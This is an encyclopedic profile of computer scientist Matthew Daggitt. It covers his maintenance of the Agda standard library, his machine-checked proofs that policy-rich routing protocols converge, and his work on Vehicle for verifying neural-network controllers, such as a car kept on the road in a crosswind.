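# Matthew Daggitt: proofs about internet routing, the Agda standard library and the verification of neural networks

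## Daggitt's career and the Agda standard library

Matthew Daggitt is a computer scientist at the University of Western Australia in Perth. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing can try only some of the cases. He has applied it to the protocols routers use to choose paths across the internet and, since about 2021, to programs that contain a neural network (a component that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of being written line by line). Since 2017 he has also led the development of the standard library for Agda, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them.

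Daggitt submitted his doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge on 18 December 2018 and received his PhD in 2019. Timothy Griffin supervised the work, and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded it. In the thesis, *An algebraic perspective on the convergence of vector-based routing protocols* (2018), Daggitt studied when routers that keep exchanging messages settle on stable routes, and formalised all of the results in Agda.

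He then worked at Curtin University, also in Perth, and at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, according to his profile at the University of Western Australia. His author page at The Conversation, a news site that academics write for, gives his title at Heriot-Watt as research associate in the School of Mathematical and Computer Sciences. There he belonged to Ekaterina Komendantskaya's Lab for AI and Verification and began work on Vehicle, a language for stating and proving requirements on neural networks. By December 2025 he was publishing from the University of Western Australia. The bibliography page *Matthew L. Daggitt* lists at least 30 papers between 2015 and 2025, including two from 2022 about zircon, a mineral that geologists use to date rocks.

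### Specifications, provers and types

Nobody can prove that a program is "correct" without first saying what it should do. A specification is that requirement, written in a language precise enough for someone to prove or refute it. For a sorting program it might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. (Leave out the second half and a program that always returns an empty list passes.)

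Agda, like Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Lean, is an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person writes the proof and the computer checks every step. In Agda, the specification is a type. Most programming languages have types such as "number" or "list of numbers", which stop a programmer from dividing a list by a word, for example. Agda has dependent types, which can also mention values, as in "list of length 3" or "list of length *n*". The type of a function that joins two lists can therefore require that lists of lengths *m* and *n* give a list of length *m* + *n*. If the code drops an element, Agda rejects it. This follows a general principle called the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a theorem is a type and a proof of the theorem is a program of that type.

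*The Agda standard library* (Daggitt, Allais and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the style with rational numbers. An ordinary program might store a fraction as two whole numbers, a numerator and a denominator, so that 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are three different pieces of data for the same number. The Agda library also stores a proof that the numerator and denominator share no factor larger than 1. The type of this proof is dependent because it mentions the numerator and denominator. No such proof exists for 2 and 4, which share the factor 2, so a program cannot construct 2/4. Every rational number therefore has one representation, and two rationals are equal exactly when their numerators and denominators match.

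This complicates even addition. The schoolbook rule turns 1/6 + 1/3 into 9/18, and the addition function has to reduce that to 1/2 and supply the proof that 1 and 2 share no factor greater than 1. Where this is inconvenient, the library has a second type of "unnormalised" fractions that don't carry the proof. In that type, 1/2 and 2/4 are equal only under a separately defined relation.

### Why Agda needs a library

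Agda depends on its standard library much more than a language like Python does, because its designers kept the language small and left out things that other languages have built in, such as numbers and strings. The library has to define them. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. The library must also define addition and prove even basic facts about it, such as that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. Daggitt and colleagues give these proofs as the other reason the library exists, because they take substantial work that each user should not have to repeat.

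Danielsson, Daggitt and Allais describe the library folder by folder in *The Agda standard library, version 2.3-dev*. It covers abstract algebra, data structures, orderings and other relations, methods of induction, input and output, and tactics, which are small programs that generate routine proofs. It lacks real numbers and tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks compute with. The maintainers aim the library at people who write proofs. On its project page, the developers of Agda rank ease of proof above the speed of checking and computing, and point anyone who needs fast code to a different library.

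Daggitt took over the existing Agda standard library in 2017, as a doctoral student who would soon need much of it for his own proofs. Running the proofs in his thesis requires version 1.0 of the library, according to the Cambridge catalogue entry. The proofs form a separate Agda library that has the same layout as the standard one and extends several of its modules. *Standard library 0.9* (Sicard-Ramírez, 2014), which announced an earlier release, described the library as "still at an experimental stage" and did not promise that existing code would keep working. From 1.0 onward, the maintainers undertook to follow the usual convention for version numbers, under which a minor release should not break users' code.

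The Agda standard library has 157 code authors, according to Ecosyste.ms' index entry *agda/agda-stdlib*. The Agda manual credits Daggitt and Guillaume Allais, now at the University of Strathclyde, for "standard library 1.0 and above", and Nils Anders Danielsson for the library without a version number. Daggitt's account published all sixteen releases from 1.0 to 2.3, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agda-stdlib-0.9*.

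### Design choices and what they cost

Mathematical objects usually admit several definitions, each convenient for different purposes. For the Agda standard library, Daggitt and colleagues chose a single repository with one canonical definition per concept, as Lean's community did for its mathematics library, mathlib. Projects built on it can then be combined without translation. In Isabelle and Rocq, they see many independent libraries, each with its own definitions, so work built on one may not be compatible with work built on another. The drawbacks of a single definition are that somebody has to choose it, a very general one tends to be awkward in simple cases, and a bad choice affects every user at once.

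The proof inside each rational number is an example of a second choice, which the paper calls the "intrinsic style", in which data structures contain the evidence that they are well formed. Tests return evidence too. In the Agda library, a function that checks whether two numbers are equal returns a proof that they are equal or a proof that they differ, rather than just a yes or no, and later code can use that proof. Daggitt and colleagues believe theirs is among the first standard libraries of any theorem prover to adopt the style throughout. The style makes data harder to build or change, because the programmer has to rebuild the evidence too.

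The library also departs from common practice in how it handles code that should work for many types. In Haskell, a functional language, the compiler sorts a list by using a type class to search for the ordering that goes with the type of the items. The Agda library mostly uses parametrised modules instead. A module of facts about orderings takes the ordering as a parameter, which the user supplies once when importing the module. This reduces how much the compiler has to search. It becomes clumsy when one file needs the module twice, say for numbers in ascending and in descending order, because every fact then has two versions with the same name and the user has to add a prefix to tell them apart.

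Parameters are also useful for logic. Agda is constructive, so a proof of "A or B" must establish a specific one of the two. Much ordinary mathematics relies on the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, even if no one can tell which. A module can take that law as a parameter. Its results then hold for anyone who supplies the law, and the rest of the library does not have to assume it.

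Agda's many optional extensions complicate the library's design because some are incompatible with each other. Each module therefore switches on only the extensions it needs. To keep track of them, Agda now classifies extensions by how they spread between modules. An "infective" extension affects every module that imports the one using it, while a "coinfective" extension affects every module that the one using it imports. Daggitt and colleagues credit the library with prompting this classification.

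### Version 2.0

On 6 July 2021 Daggitt wrote to the Agda mailing list, in *Starting work on v2.0 of the Agda Standard Library* (2021), that the community had "accumulated enough bad design decisions" to justify a new major version that would break some existing code. He conceded that such changes are unpopular. But he argued that people still understand rather little about how to design large bodies of work in dependently typed languages, so early mistakes are to be expected, and that finding good designs matters more in the long run than continuing to build on poor ones. He expected the great majority of code written for version 1.7 to still work.

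Version 2.0 took nearly two and a half years. Daggitt announced the first release candidate in *Standard library v2.0* (2023) on 19 October 2023, a second on 26 November, and the final release on 12 December. In *Agda Standard Library version 2.0* (2023), he no longer offered the earlier reassurance. He warned that code written for 1.7 might fail, and hoped that it would be cleaner and simpler once converted. He also reported that 30% of all contributions ever made to the library had gone into this version.

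The official list of changes, copied in the repository *PLFA agda exercises*, illustrates what "bad design decisions" meant in practice. Division is the clearest case. Dividing by zero makes no sense, so in the intrinsic style the division function requires a proof that the divisor is not zero. Up to version 1.7, that proof was a hidden argument. Agda could work it out for a plain number such as 4, but for a variable *n* the user often had to construct it and pass it in at each use. The developers called this arrangement "extremely clunky". In version 2.0 the proof became an instance argument, so Agda searches for a suitable proof among those available at that point in the code. Once a proof that *n* is not zero is in scope, the user can just write `m / n`. This is close to the type-class mechanism that the library otherwise mostly avoids, and it seems to be the better tool for small facts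 that are needed constantly.

Other changes removed duplicated effort. To show that something is a ring (a structure with addition and multiplication that behave roughly as they do for whole numbers), a user of version 1.7 had to prove separately that multiplying by zero gives zero, even though the other ring laws imply it. Since 0 + 0 = 0, *x*·0 = *x*·(0 + 0) = *x*·0 + *x*·0, and subtracting *x*·0 from both sides leaves 0 = *x*·0. The maintainers deleted the requirement, which is an improvement but breaks any code that supplied the proof. They also renamed the modules under `Category` to `Effect`, because the old name made it harder to bring in a separate library for category theory, an abstract branch of algebra. They reduced the dependencies among core modules, which now load much faster.

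One important correction was to the library's general definition of a prime element, which had omitted the condition that a prime must not divide 1, so 1 itself counted as prime. Agda had checked every proof about primes against that definition, and the proofs were valid, but the definition was wrong. A theorem prover cannot detect this kind of mistake because it checks proofs against the specification, so a person has to read the definition and notice that it differs from what mathematicians mean. The correction is also the best argument for Daggitt's position in 2021, since a promise never to break users' code would have kept the error in place.

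Users had to convert their work to version 2.0. Jacques Carette of McMaster University, who co-wrote the category theory library and also contributes to the standard library, announced a matching release two weeks later in *New agda-categories released (to match agda-stdlib 2.0)* (2023). The proofs from Daggitt's thesis now require version 2.0 too.

### The 2025 paper and the library today

The paper describing version 2.0 appeared in the *Journal of Open Source Software* on 20 December 2025, two years after the release. It has 17 authors, in approximate order of contribution, with Daggitt first. Under the heading of impact, Daggitt and colleagues list six projects that use the library:

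- the online textbook *Programming Language Foundations in Agda*
- the category theory library
- a study of the type system of Scala, a programming language
- a calculus for Esterel, another programming language
- a tool for designing hardware circuits
- Daggitt and Griffin's routing proofs

The projects vary widely, but all except the circuit work, five of the six, involve at least one author of the paper. The list is therefore good evidence that the library can support serious research, but weaker evidence of how widely people other than its developers use it.

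Proofs do not show that code runs fast, and they do not cover the places where Agda calls software written in another language, or the macros that generate Agda code. Those parts need ordinary tests, but Daggitt and colleagues admit in their paper that the library's test suite is incomplete because the community does not treat it as a priority. Among the errors that version 2.0 fixed was a wrong assumption that the exit code a program returns to the operating system can never be negative, which no proof inside Agda would have caught. Version 2.0 also added a framework for "golden" tests, which run a program and compare its output with a stored correct answer, so users can test their own work more easily.

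Later releases have been smaller. Daggitt announced *Agda Standard Library Version 2.2* (2025) in January 2025, and 2.3 followed. The latest is version 2.4, which Arch Linux built as the package *agda-stdlib 2.4-2* (2026) on 27 September 2026. On his university profile, Daggitt still describes himself as the library's chief maintainer, a job he does in his spare time.

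## Cambridge: proving that routing protocols settle on one answer

A router keeps a table that lists, for each destination, the neighbour to which it should pass data. In the protocols Daggitt studied at Cambridge, routers fill in these tables themselves, without a central computer. Each router sends its neighbours its best route to each destination. A neighbour adjusts the route for the link between them, compares the result with the route already in its table and keeps the better one. If its table changes, it tells its neighbours about the change. Engineers call these distributed Bellman–Ford (DBF) protocols, after a shortest-path algorithm from the 1950s.

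In his thesis, Daggitt describes a network of four routers in which the best route is the shortest. Router 1 is at distance 1 from router 0, and router 2 is at distance 1 from router 1. Router 3 is at distance 4 from router 1 and distance 2 from router 2. If router 3's message reaches router 2 before router 1's does, router 2 adopts the path 2–3–1–0, which has length 7 and is the longest in the network. When router 1's message arrives, router 2 switches to 2–1–0, with length 2, and router 3 can then shorten its own route from 5 to 4. The routers end up with the same routes as they would have if router 1's message had arrived first.

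### Oscillations and wedgies

The internet consists of separately owned networks that exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Carrying other companies' traffic costs money, so operators write policies that reject some routes and promote others. Their main tool is the "local preference", a number that an operator can set at will and that BGP compares before path length.

Suppose routers 1 and 2 each have a direct link to router 0, but each router's operator ranks the route through the other router above the direct link. Both routers start on their direct links and advertise them. If they update at the same moment, both switch to the other's route. Each then receives an update showing that the other's route leads back through itself, so it returns to its direct link, and the cycle can repeat forever. If router 1 switches first, router 2 has to stay on its direct link because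 router 1's route now runs through router 2, and the network is stable. If router 2 switches first, the network settles with router 1 on its direct link and router 2 routing through router 1.

Two stable states are a problem when the operators intended only one. For example, traffic may get stuck on an expensive link that a company installed only as a backup. Geoff Huston and Daggitt's supervisor, Timothy Griffin, named this a "BGP wedgie" in 2005. To get out of one, operators have to intervene manually and sometimes cooperate with competitors, and none of them can see the whole network.

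Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford had shown in 2001 that BGP settles if every network follows certain commercial rules, such as always choosing a paying customer's route over anyone else's. Daggitt objects that somebody has to check that no chain of customers and providers loops back on itself, and check again whenever the network grows, which requires information that companies prefer to keep secret. He also objects that the rules exclude many harmless policies and do not prevent wedgies.

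### Routing algebras

The algebraic approach separates the problem that routers are solving from the algorithm they use to solve it. A routing algebra describes the problem. Daggitt and Griffin (2021), in *Formally Verified Convergence of Policy-Rich DBF Routing Protocols*, build one from six parts:

| Part | Meaning | For shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Route values | What a router stores about a route | The lengths 0, 1, 2, … and ∞ |
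| Choice, or "best" | Picks the preferred of two values | Take the smaller |
| Policies | Change a value when a route crosses a link | Add the length of the link |
| Trivial route | A router's route to itself | 0 |
| Invalid route | No route at all | ∞ |
| Blocking policies | Stand for missing links | Add ∞ |

The parts have to obey some basic rules. For instance, the order in which a router compares routes must not affect which one it chooses, and extending an invalid route must give an invalid route. Other problems have the same structure. To find the path with the most bandwidth, for example, the router takes the larger of two values, and each link caps the value at its own capacity.

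Classical routing theory also assumes distributivity:

f(best(a, b)) = best(f(a), f(b))

On the left, a neighbour picks the better of routes *a* and *b* and sends only that one, and the router applies its policy *f* to it. On the right, the router receives both routes, applies *f* to each and picks the better result. For shortest paths the two sides agree, because adding the same length to two numbers does not change which is smaller. When distributivity holds, the routers end up with the best possible path between every pair of routers.

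A conditional policy can break distributivity. Let *f* reject every route that passes through router 9 and add 1 to the length of any other. The neighbour has a route *a* of length 3 through router 9 and a route *b* of length 5 that avoids it. The neighbour's best route is *a*, and *f*(*a*) = ∞, so the left side is ∞. But *f*(*b*) = 6, so the right side is 6. The neighbour advertises only *a*, so the router gets no usable route from it, even though it would have accepted *b*. Operators routinely filter routes like this, so a theory that requires distributivity can't describe the internet.

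### The strictly increasing condition

A weaker condition still allows such policies. An algebra is strictly increasing if, for every policy *f* and every valid route *x*,

x < f(x)

where "<" means "is preferred to". In other words, extending a route always makes it worse. The filter above satisfies this, since 6 is worse than 5 and an invalid route is worse than any valid one. If two policies satisfy it, so does "if some condition holds, apply the first, otherwise the second", and operators can therefore combine policies freely.

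The two routers that oscillated do not satisfy this condition. Their direct routes are *d*₁ and *d*₂. Router 1 prefers the extension of router 2's direct route over its own direct route, so *f*(*d*₂) < *d*₁. If the algebra were strictly increasing, then *d*₂ < *f*(*d*₂), and so *d*₂ < *d*₁. The same argument for router 2 gives *d*₁ < *d*₂. These cannot both be true, so that pair of policies cannot be expressed in a strictly increasing algebra.

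In path-vector protocols, of which BGP is the main example, each route carries the list of routers on its path, and a router rejects any route that already includes it. João Sobrinho proved in 2005 that if the algebra is strictly increasing, such a protocol converges, meaning that it reaches a stable state, on every network. If the algebra is not strictly increasing, there is some network on which the protocol never converges. Sobrinho also showed that, even then, it converges on any network that is "free", meaning that the network contains no ring of routers in which each one's route could displace the next one's.

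Without distributivity, the stable state may be only locally optimal. Each router has the best route it can get given what its neighbours have chosen, but the path between some pairs of routers may be worse than the best one in the network.

### What Daggitt, Gurney and Griffin added

Sobrinho had not shown that a protocol always reaches the *same* stable state, and had assumed that messages arrive reliably and in order. In a paper at the 2018 SIGCOMM networking conference, Daggitt, Alexander Gurney and Griffin proved, without assuming that messages arrive reliably or in order, that a strictly increasing path-vector protocol always reaches the same final state on a given network, whatever the routers' tables contained at the start. This makes wedgies impossible. Daggitt and Griffin later extended the paper's results.

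The result also holds if the network loses, delays, reorders or duplicates messages. BGP runs over TCP, which prevents such faults by numbering and acknowledging packets, but this adds traffic. Daggitt suggests that a future protocol could use UDP, which is lighter but doesn't prevent these faults. That protocol would need to do more than send each update once, as BGP does, because a lost update would never be replaced. The theorem requires a long enough quiet period in which routers keep updating and fresh messages keep getting through, which suits protocols that resend their whole tables at regular intervals.

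They also proved convergence for distance-vector protocols, which send only the value of a route and not its path. These protocols have a well-known weakness called counting to infinity. *Rate of convergence of increasing path-vector routing protocols*, by Daggitt and Griffin, illustrates it with three routers in a line, 0–1–2, joined by links of length 1. Routers 1 and 2 are at distances 1 and 2 from router 0. When the link between 0 and 1 fails, router 2 still advertises a route of length 2, so router 1 adopts it with length 3. The route is useless because it goes through router 1 itself, but the message doesn't include the path. Router 2's distance then rises to 4, router 1's to 5, router 2's to 6, and so on without end.

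The Routing Information Protocol (RIP), one of the oldest distance-vector protocols, stops the count by treating 16 as infinity. This is a crude fix, because RIP routers broadcast every 30 seconds by default, so even a count to 16 takes minutes, and the protocol is useful only in small networks. The theorem shows that any strictly increasing distance-vector protocol with a finite set of route values converges to a single state, even if it doesn't compute shortest paths. A protocol like RIP could therefore have conditional policies like BGP's, which designers have hardly explored.

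The thesis left open what happens on free networks when the algebra is not strictly increasing. By 2021, Daggitt and Griffin had proved that path-vector protocols, and distance-vector protocols with finitely many values, also converge to a single state in this case.

### How the proof works

The number of possible message orders grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it is very hard to reason about them directly. Daggitt avoided this by recognising that routing is an asynchronous iteration, a computation in which many computers repeatedly update their own parts of an answer using possibly outdated copies of the other parts. Mathematicians had studied such computations since the 1970s.

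The proof begins with an idealised protocol in which all routers exchange tables and update at the same instant. Let *X* be the state of the whole network, and let *X*ᵢⱼ be router *i*'s route to router *j*. One round produces a new state *F*(*X*), in which router *i* applies its policies to the routes to *j* that its neighbours offer and picks the best result. Each router's route to itself is always the trivial one. A state is stable if *F*(*X*) = *X*.

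The next step is to define a distance between states, which Daggitt's thesis does first for a finite, strictly increasing algebra. The height of a route is the number of route values that are no better than it, counting itself. The invalid route has height 1, and better routes have greater heights. The distance between two states is the height of the best route that either state has in a table entry where they differ, or 0 if they agree everywhere.

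One round takes two different states, *X* and *Y*, to *F*(*X*) and *F*(*Y*). If these still disagree about router *i*'s route to *j*, one of them, say *F*(*X*), has the better route. Router *i* got that route by extending the route *X*ₖⱼ of some neighbour *k*. Extending a route makes it worse, so *X*ₖⱼ has a greater height than the new route. *Y*ₖⱼ must differ from *X*ₖⱼ, since otherwise router *k* would have offered the same route in *Y*, and router *i* would have ended up with a route at least as good. Every disagreement after the round therefore comes from a disagreement at a greater height before it, so the distance has fallen by at least 1.

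The distance between two states is a whole number, so it cannot keep shrinking forever. Each round brings the successive states *X* and *F*(*X*) closer until they are equal, at which point the network is stable. There is exactly one stable state, because if there were two, a round would have to bring them closer together while changing neither. RIP has 17 route values (0 to 15, and 16 for "unreachable"), so no two states are more than 17 apart and 17 rounds are always enough.

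The proof needs an extra step for path-vector protocols because they may have infinitely many route values. After a link fails or a policy changes, some tables contain stale routes, whose values no longer match their paths. A round can only produce a stale route by extending an existing one, so the shortest stale path gets longer each time. After *n* rounds in a network of *n* routers, any surviving stale path would have to visit some router twice, and routers reject such paths. The remaining routes correspond to loop-free paths in the current network, of which there are finitely many, so the earlier argument applies. Daggitt combines the two stages into one distance by counting any disagreement that involves a stale route as larger than any that does not.

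A general theorem then extends the result to real, disorderly message timing, so nobody has to reason about individual messages again. It relies on stretches of time called pseudocycles, in which every router first stops receiving messages from before the stretch began and then updates at least once. During a pseudocycle, the asynchronous protocol makes at least as much progress as the idealised one makes in a round.

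Aydin Üresin and Michel Dubois published an influential version of this theory in 1990, and Gurney later restated it in terms of distances. Both versions assume that the same computers work on the same problem throughout. In the thesis, and later in the paper "Dynamic Asynchronous Iterations", Daggitt and Griffin generalised the theory to let computers join, leave and restart and to let the problem itself change. This matters for routing because old messages can keep arriving after the network has changed.

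### How long it takes

The proof above bounds the number of rounds needed to converge by the number of loop-free paths, which gives a worst case on the order of *n*! for *n* routers. In their 2018 paper on the rate of convergence, Daggitt and Griffin lowered the bound to *n*² − *n* + 1 rounds.

For nine routers, 9! is 362,880 rounds, while the new bound is 73. At RIP's pace of one round every 30 seconds, 362,880 rounds would take about 126 days, and 73 would take about 37 minutes. For 20 routers, the figures are about 2.4 quintillion rounds and 381.

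The proof works through the routers one by one as they settle. The next one is always the unsettled router with the best available route into the settled part of the network. In a distributive algebra, this router settles in the next round. In other algebras, "junk" routes, based on choices that other routers have since abandoned, can delay it. These routes can survive only by growing longer, so within *n* rounds they would contain a loop, and routers discard routes with loops. The destination settles in the first round, and each of the other *n* − 1 routers takes at most *n* more.

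Daggitt and Griffin also showed that nobody can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. They designed a family of networks in which one pair of routers releases a junk route that circulates among the others for as long as possible. When it disappears, the next pair releases another. Their nine-router example takes 17 rounds to converge, while a network of that size with a distributive algebra takes at most about 8. Together the two results give a tight bound of Θ(*n*²), meaning that the worst case grows in proportion to *n*². Daggitt expects that real networks would rarely come near this worst case, since small changes to the policies in the example make it converge much faster.

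They counted rounds rather than messages because many messages travel in parallel, and even a shortest-path protocol can need exponentially many messages. The bound does not cover free networks with algebras that are not strictly increasing. As of 2021, the worst case for path-vector protocols on those networks was known only to lie between *n*² and *n*!.

### Checking the proofs in Agda

Daggitt formalised everything in the thesis in Agda except the claim that the slow networks take on the order of *n*² rounds. He judged that this claim would be laborious to formalise and less harmful if wrong, so he checked it with Python scripts instead. The Agda code came to more than 27,000 lines, and he submitted 10,000 of them to the standard library.

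During this work, Ran Zmigrod, Daggitt and Griffin found that two propositions in Üresin and Dubois's 1990 paper, which had been widely cited for decades, were false. They reported this at the 2018 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving. Daggitt's routing results did not depend on either proposition.

Daggitt and Griffin also overlooked a case in their own handwritten proof that the distance shrinks for path-vector protocols, and noticed only when they formalised it in Agda. They then reorganised the proof. Formalisation showed which assumptions the proofs used. For example, the distance need not obey the triangle inequality or even be symmetric, and Daggitt doubts that anyone would have spotted this on paper.

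Others can use the result as a library. Once a designer has described a new protocol's algebra in Agda and proved that it satisfies the conditions, the convergence theorem applies automatically. Daggitt estimates that this takes a matter of hours. The designer can also run the model on a chosen network and sequence of events.

To demonstrate this, Daggitt built a policy language with many of BGP's features. Each valid route has a level (a local preference), a set of tags called communities, and a path. A router picks the route with the lowest level, then the shortest path, and breaks ties by comparing the paths in dictionary order. A policy can reject a route, raise its level, add or remove tags, or pad its path to make it less attractive. It can also do any of these only when a condition holds, such as "the path includes router 8 and the route does not have tag 2". No instruction lowers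 the level or shortens the path, so nobody can write a policy that improves a route. The language is therefore safe by construction, so operators do not need to check their policies against each other.

### The gap between the model and the internet

BGP fails the conditions in two ways. One of its tie-breaking rules, the multi-exit discriminator, can make the outcome depend on the order in which a router compares routes. More seriously, networks erase their local preferences before passing routes on, to keep their business arrangements private, and the receiving network can assign any preference it likes. A route can therefore become more attractive as it travels, so the algebra is not strictly increasing. Daggitt's language avoids this problem by keeping the level visible and never letting it fall, which competing companies do not want. Daggitt and Griffin leave open whether agreements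 between neighbouring networks could restore the condition without exposing the preferences. They write that if this needs global coordination, the solution will have to be political.

Data centres look more promising. Many of them run BGP internally, and a single operator controls every router, so it doesn't need to keep its routing policies secret. Daggitt and Griffin propose that tools such as Propane, which generates BGP configurations from a description of the desired traffic, could check that every policy is strictly increasing, or at least warn when one is not.

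Even then, the proof would cover the design and not the software on the routers, so a programming error could still break a protocol whose algebra is sound. The model also leaves out many details of real protocols, such as the delays BGP imposes between updates and the requests that routers send under newer protocols such as Babel, to confirm with the original router that a doubtful route is safe. Daggitt chose this level of abstraction so that one proof would cover a whole family of protocols, including ones that nobody has designed yet.

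## Heriot-Watt: Vehicle and the car that must stay on the road

On 6 April 2021, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Daggitt published an article for general readers, *Perfecting self-driving cars*, in The Conversation. They argued that safety worries were holding these cars back, because the public expects much more of them than of human drivers. A car that recognises a pedestrian and stops 99% of the time would be a success in a research lab, they wrote, but "a killing machine in the real world". More test drives can't prove that a car is safe, since new situations that nobody has tried keep arising on the road. They wanted researchers to train a car's neural network to obey each rule of the highway code, and then prove that it does so in all circumstances.

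They expected the rules themselves to be difficult. The highway code lists things drivers "must never" do, but two rules occasionally conflict and the car has to break one. They thought lawyers, engineers and policymakers would have to help decide which one. They hoped their project, AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction), would have a prototype tool for this kind of collaboration by 2024. AISEC also funded Vehicle, which is narrower. Its standard example is a car with only one rule, to stay on the road.

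### What a neural network solver does

A neural network solver takes a trained network and a list of inequalities about its inputs and outputs, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. To prove a property of the network, the user gives the solver inequalities that describe a violation of it. Any input the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input.

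The search is feasible because the parts of a network are simple. A typical node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes which nodes output zero, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But *n* nodes give 2ⁿ combinations, so a solver such as Marabou has to rule out large groups of them at once. Solvers based on abstract interpretation take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain the outputs. This is faster, but if the calculated range is too wide, the solver can't determine whether a counterexample exists.

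More than a dozen solvers now accept queries in a common format called VNN-LIB, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. These queries are very low-level. They refer to a network's inputs as x₀, x₁ and so on, with one for each pixel if the input is an image, and "nobody wants to write these by hand", as Daggitt (2026) put it in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a talk to Australian and New Zealand researchers. The bigger problem is probably that an engineer who knows how the car should behave cannot read such a query to check that it describes that behaviour. If the query is wrong, the solver will prove the wrong thing, as Agda did with its faulty definition of a prime.

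### A car in a cross-wind

The example adapts a problem that Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore published in 1990, in which a conventional program steered the car. The car drives in a crosswind along a straight road whose edges are 3 metres either side of the centre line. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The controller, now a neural network, receives the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y*, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road.

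A solver cannot prove this by itself, because it deals only with the network and has no model of roads or wind. In Agda a person can model both, but a large network is too much for Agda to handle. Daggitt and his co-authors therefore split the proof in two, using a requirement ψ on the controller:

- The network satisfies ψ.
- Any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road.

A solver proves the first statement. A person proves the second in Agda, where the network need not appear at all because the statement covers every possible controller. In this example, ψ says that whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,

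|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

An ideal controller would return exactly *y* − 2*x*, which equals −(*x* − *y*) − *x*. The term −(*x* − *y*) cancels the car's sideways movement during the last step, and −*x* brings the car back to the centre. ψ allows the network's output to differ from this ideal value by up to 1.25.

Let *p* be the car's previous position, *p*′ its current one and *p*″ its next one. In each step, the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the wind speed. These came to *p*′ − *p* in the last step. In the next step they change by the controller's correction *c* and the change in the wind *d*, so

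p″ = p′ + (p′ − p) + c + d = 2p′ − p + c + d

The controller doesn't know the true positions. It has the readings *x* = *p*′ + *e*′ and *y* = *p* + *e*, where *e*′ and *e* are the new and old sensor errors. Substituting *p*′ = *x* − *e*′ and *p* = *y* − *e* gives

p″ = d − 2e′ + e + (c + 2x − y)

The wind contributes at most 1, the new sensor error at most 0.5 and the old one at most 0.25. ψ keeps the term in brackets below 1.25. The next position is therefore less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 metres from the centre.

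This uses ψ, which applies only if both readings are within 3.25. If the car was on the road both times, they are, because the sensor is off by at most 0.25. So if two successive positions are on the road, the next one is too. The car starts at the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity, so its first step takes it at most 1 metre away. By induction, it stays on the road forever.

Other tools, such as CORA, analyse a network and its surroundings together and need no human proof. But they usually guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps, and slow down rapidly as that number grows. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that such tools would not help prove this theorem, because it has no time limit.

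The theorem depends on assumptions that leave no slack. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the same sum would come to 3.15 and the proof would fail. The model also checks the car's position only once per step and lets the wind speed and the car's sideways velocity grow without limit, though a real car's sideways velocity is limited.

### One specification, three outputs

ψ has to reach three different pieces of software: the one that trains the network, the solver and the theorem prover. Each has its own input format, so people usually write the requirement three times and trust that the versions agree. A specification should be written once and work for all of them, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues argued in *The Vehicle Tutorial* (2023). In Vehicle, ψ can be written like this:

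```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Readings -> Readings
scale r = [(r ! 0 + 4) / 8, (r ! 1 + 4) / 8]

inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = -3.25 <= r ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= r ! 1 <= 3.25

corrects : Readings -> Bool
corrects r = -1.25 < controller (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * (r ! 0) - r ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => corrects r
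```

`Tensor Real [2]` is a list of two real numbers. The first, `r ! 0`, is the current reading, and the second, `r ! 1`, is the previous one. The line after `@network` gives only the controller's type. The user supplies the file with the trained network later, so the same specification works for any candidate network. The last line requires the controller's correction to be close enough to the ideal for all readings `r` in range. The function `scale` converts the readings for the network.

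A network trained only on data will often break the requirement, so Vehicle can turn the specification into a loss function, a score that training tries to reduce. It does this with a differentiable logic, which replaces "true" and "false" with a scale. In the version from Daggitt's 2026 talk, 0 is true and 1 is false. If two statements have scores *a* and *b*, joining them with "or" gives *ab*, and joining them with "and" gives *a* + *b* − *ab*.

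Suppose the two scores are 0.2 and 0.5. Then "or" gives 0.1 and "and" gives 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. If an adjustment to the network lowers the second score to 0.4, "and" falls to 0.52. Ordinary logic would give "false" both times, but the loss function gives a lower value after the adjustment, so training can continue in the same direction. However, some familiar laws of logic fail. Stating the same requirement twice should change nothing, yet "and" turns two scores of 0.5 into 0.75. Vehicle offers several such logics, and Daggitt lists the trade-off between good logical behaviour and good training as an open research question. This training does not guarantee that the finished network satisfies ψ, so a solver still has to check it.

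For verification, Vehicle also compiles the specification into queries for the solver Marabou. Marabou looks for counterexamples, so Vehicle first negates the requirement. The correction can be too low or too high, so there are two queries, and ψ holds if neither has a solution.

**Proof.** Finally, Vehicle writes an Agda file that states ψ as a type. The controller appears in it as a function whose contents Agda cannot inspect. In place of a proof, the file calls Vehicle to check whether the solver has verified the property. Vehicle looks up the stored result rather than rerunning the solver, because people recheck Agda files several times a minute and Marabou took about 20 seconds on this example in 2022.

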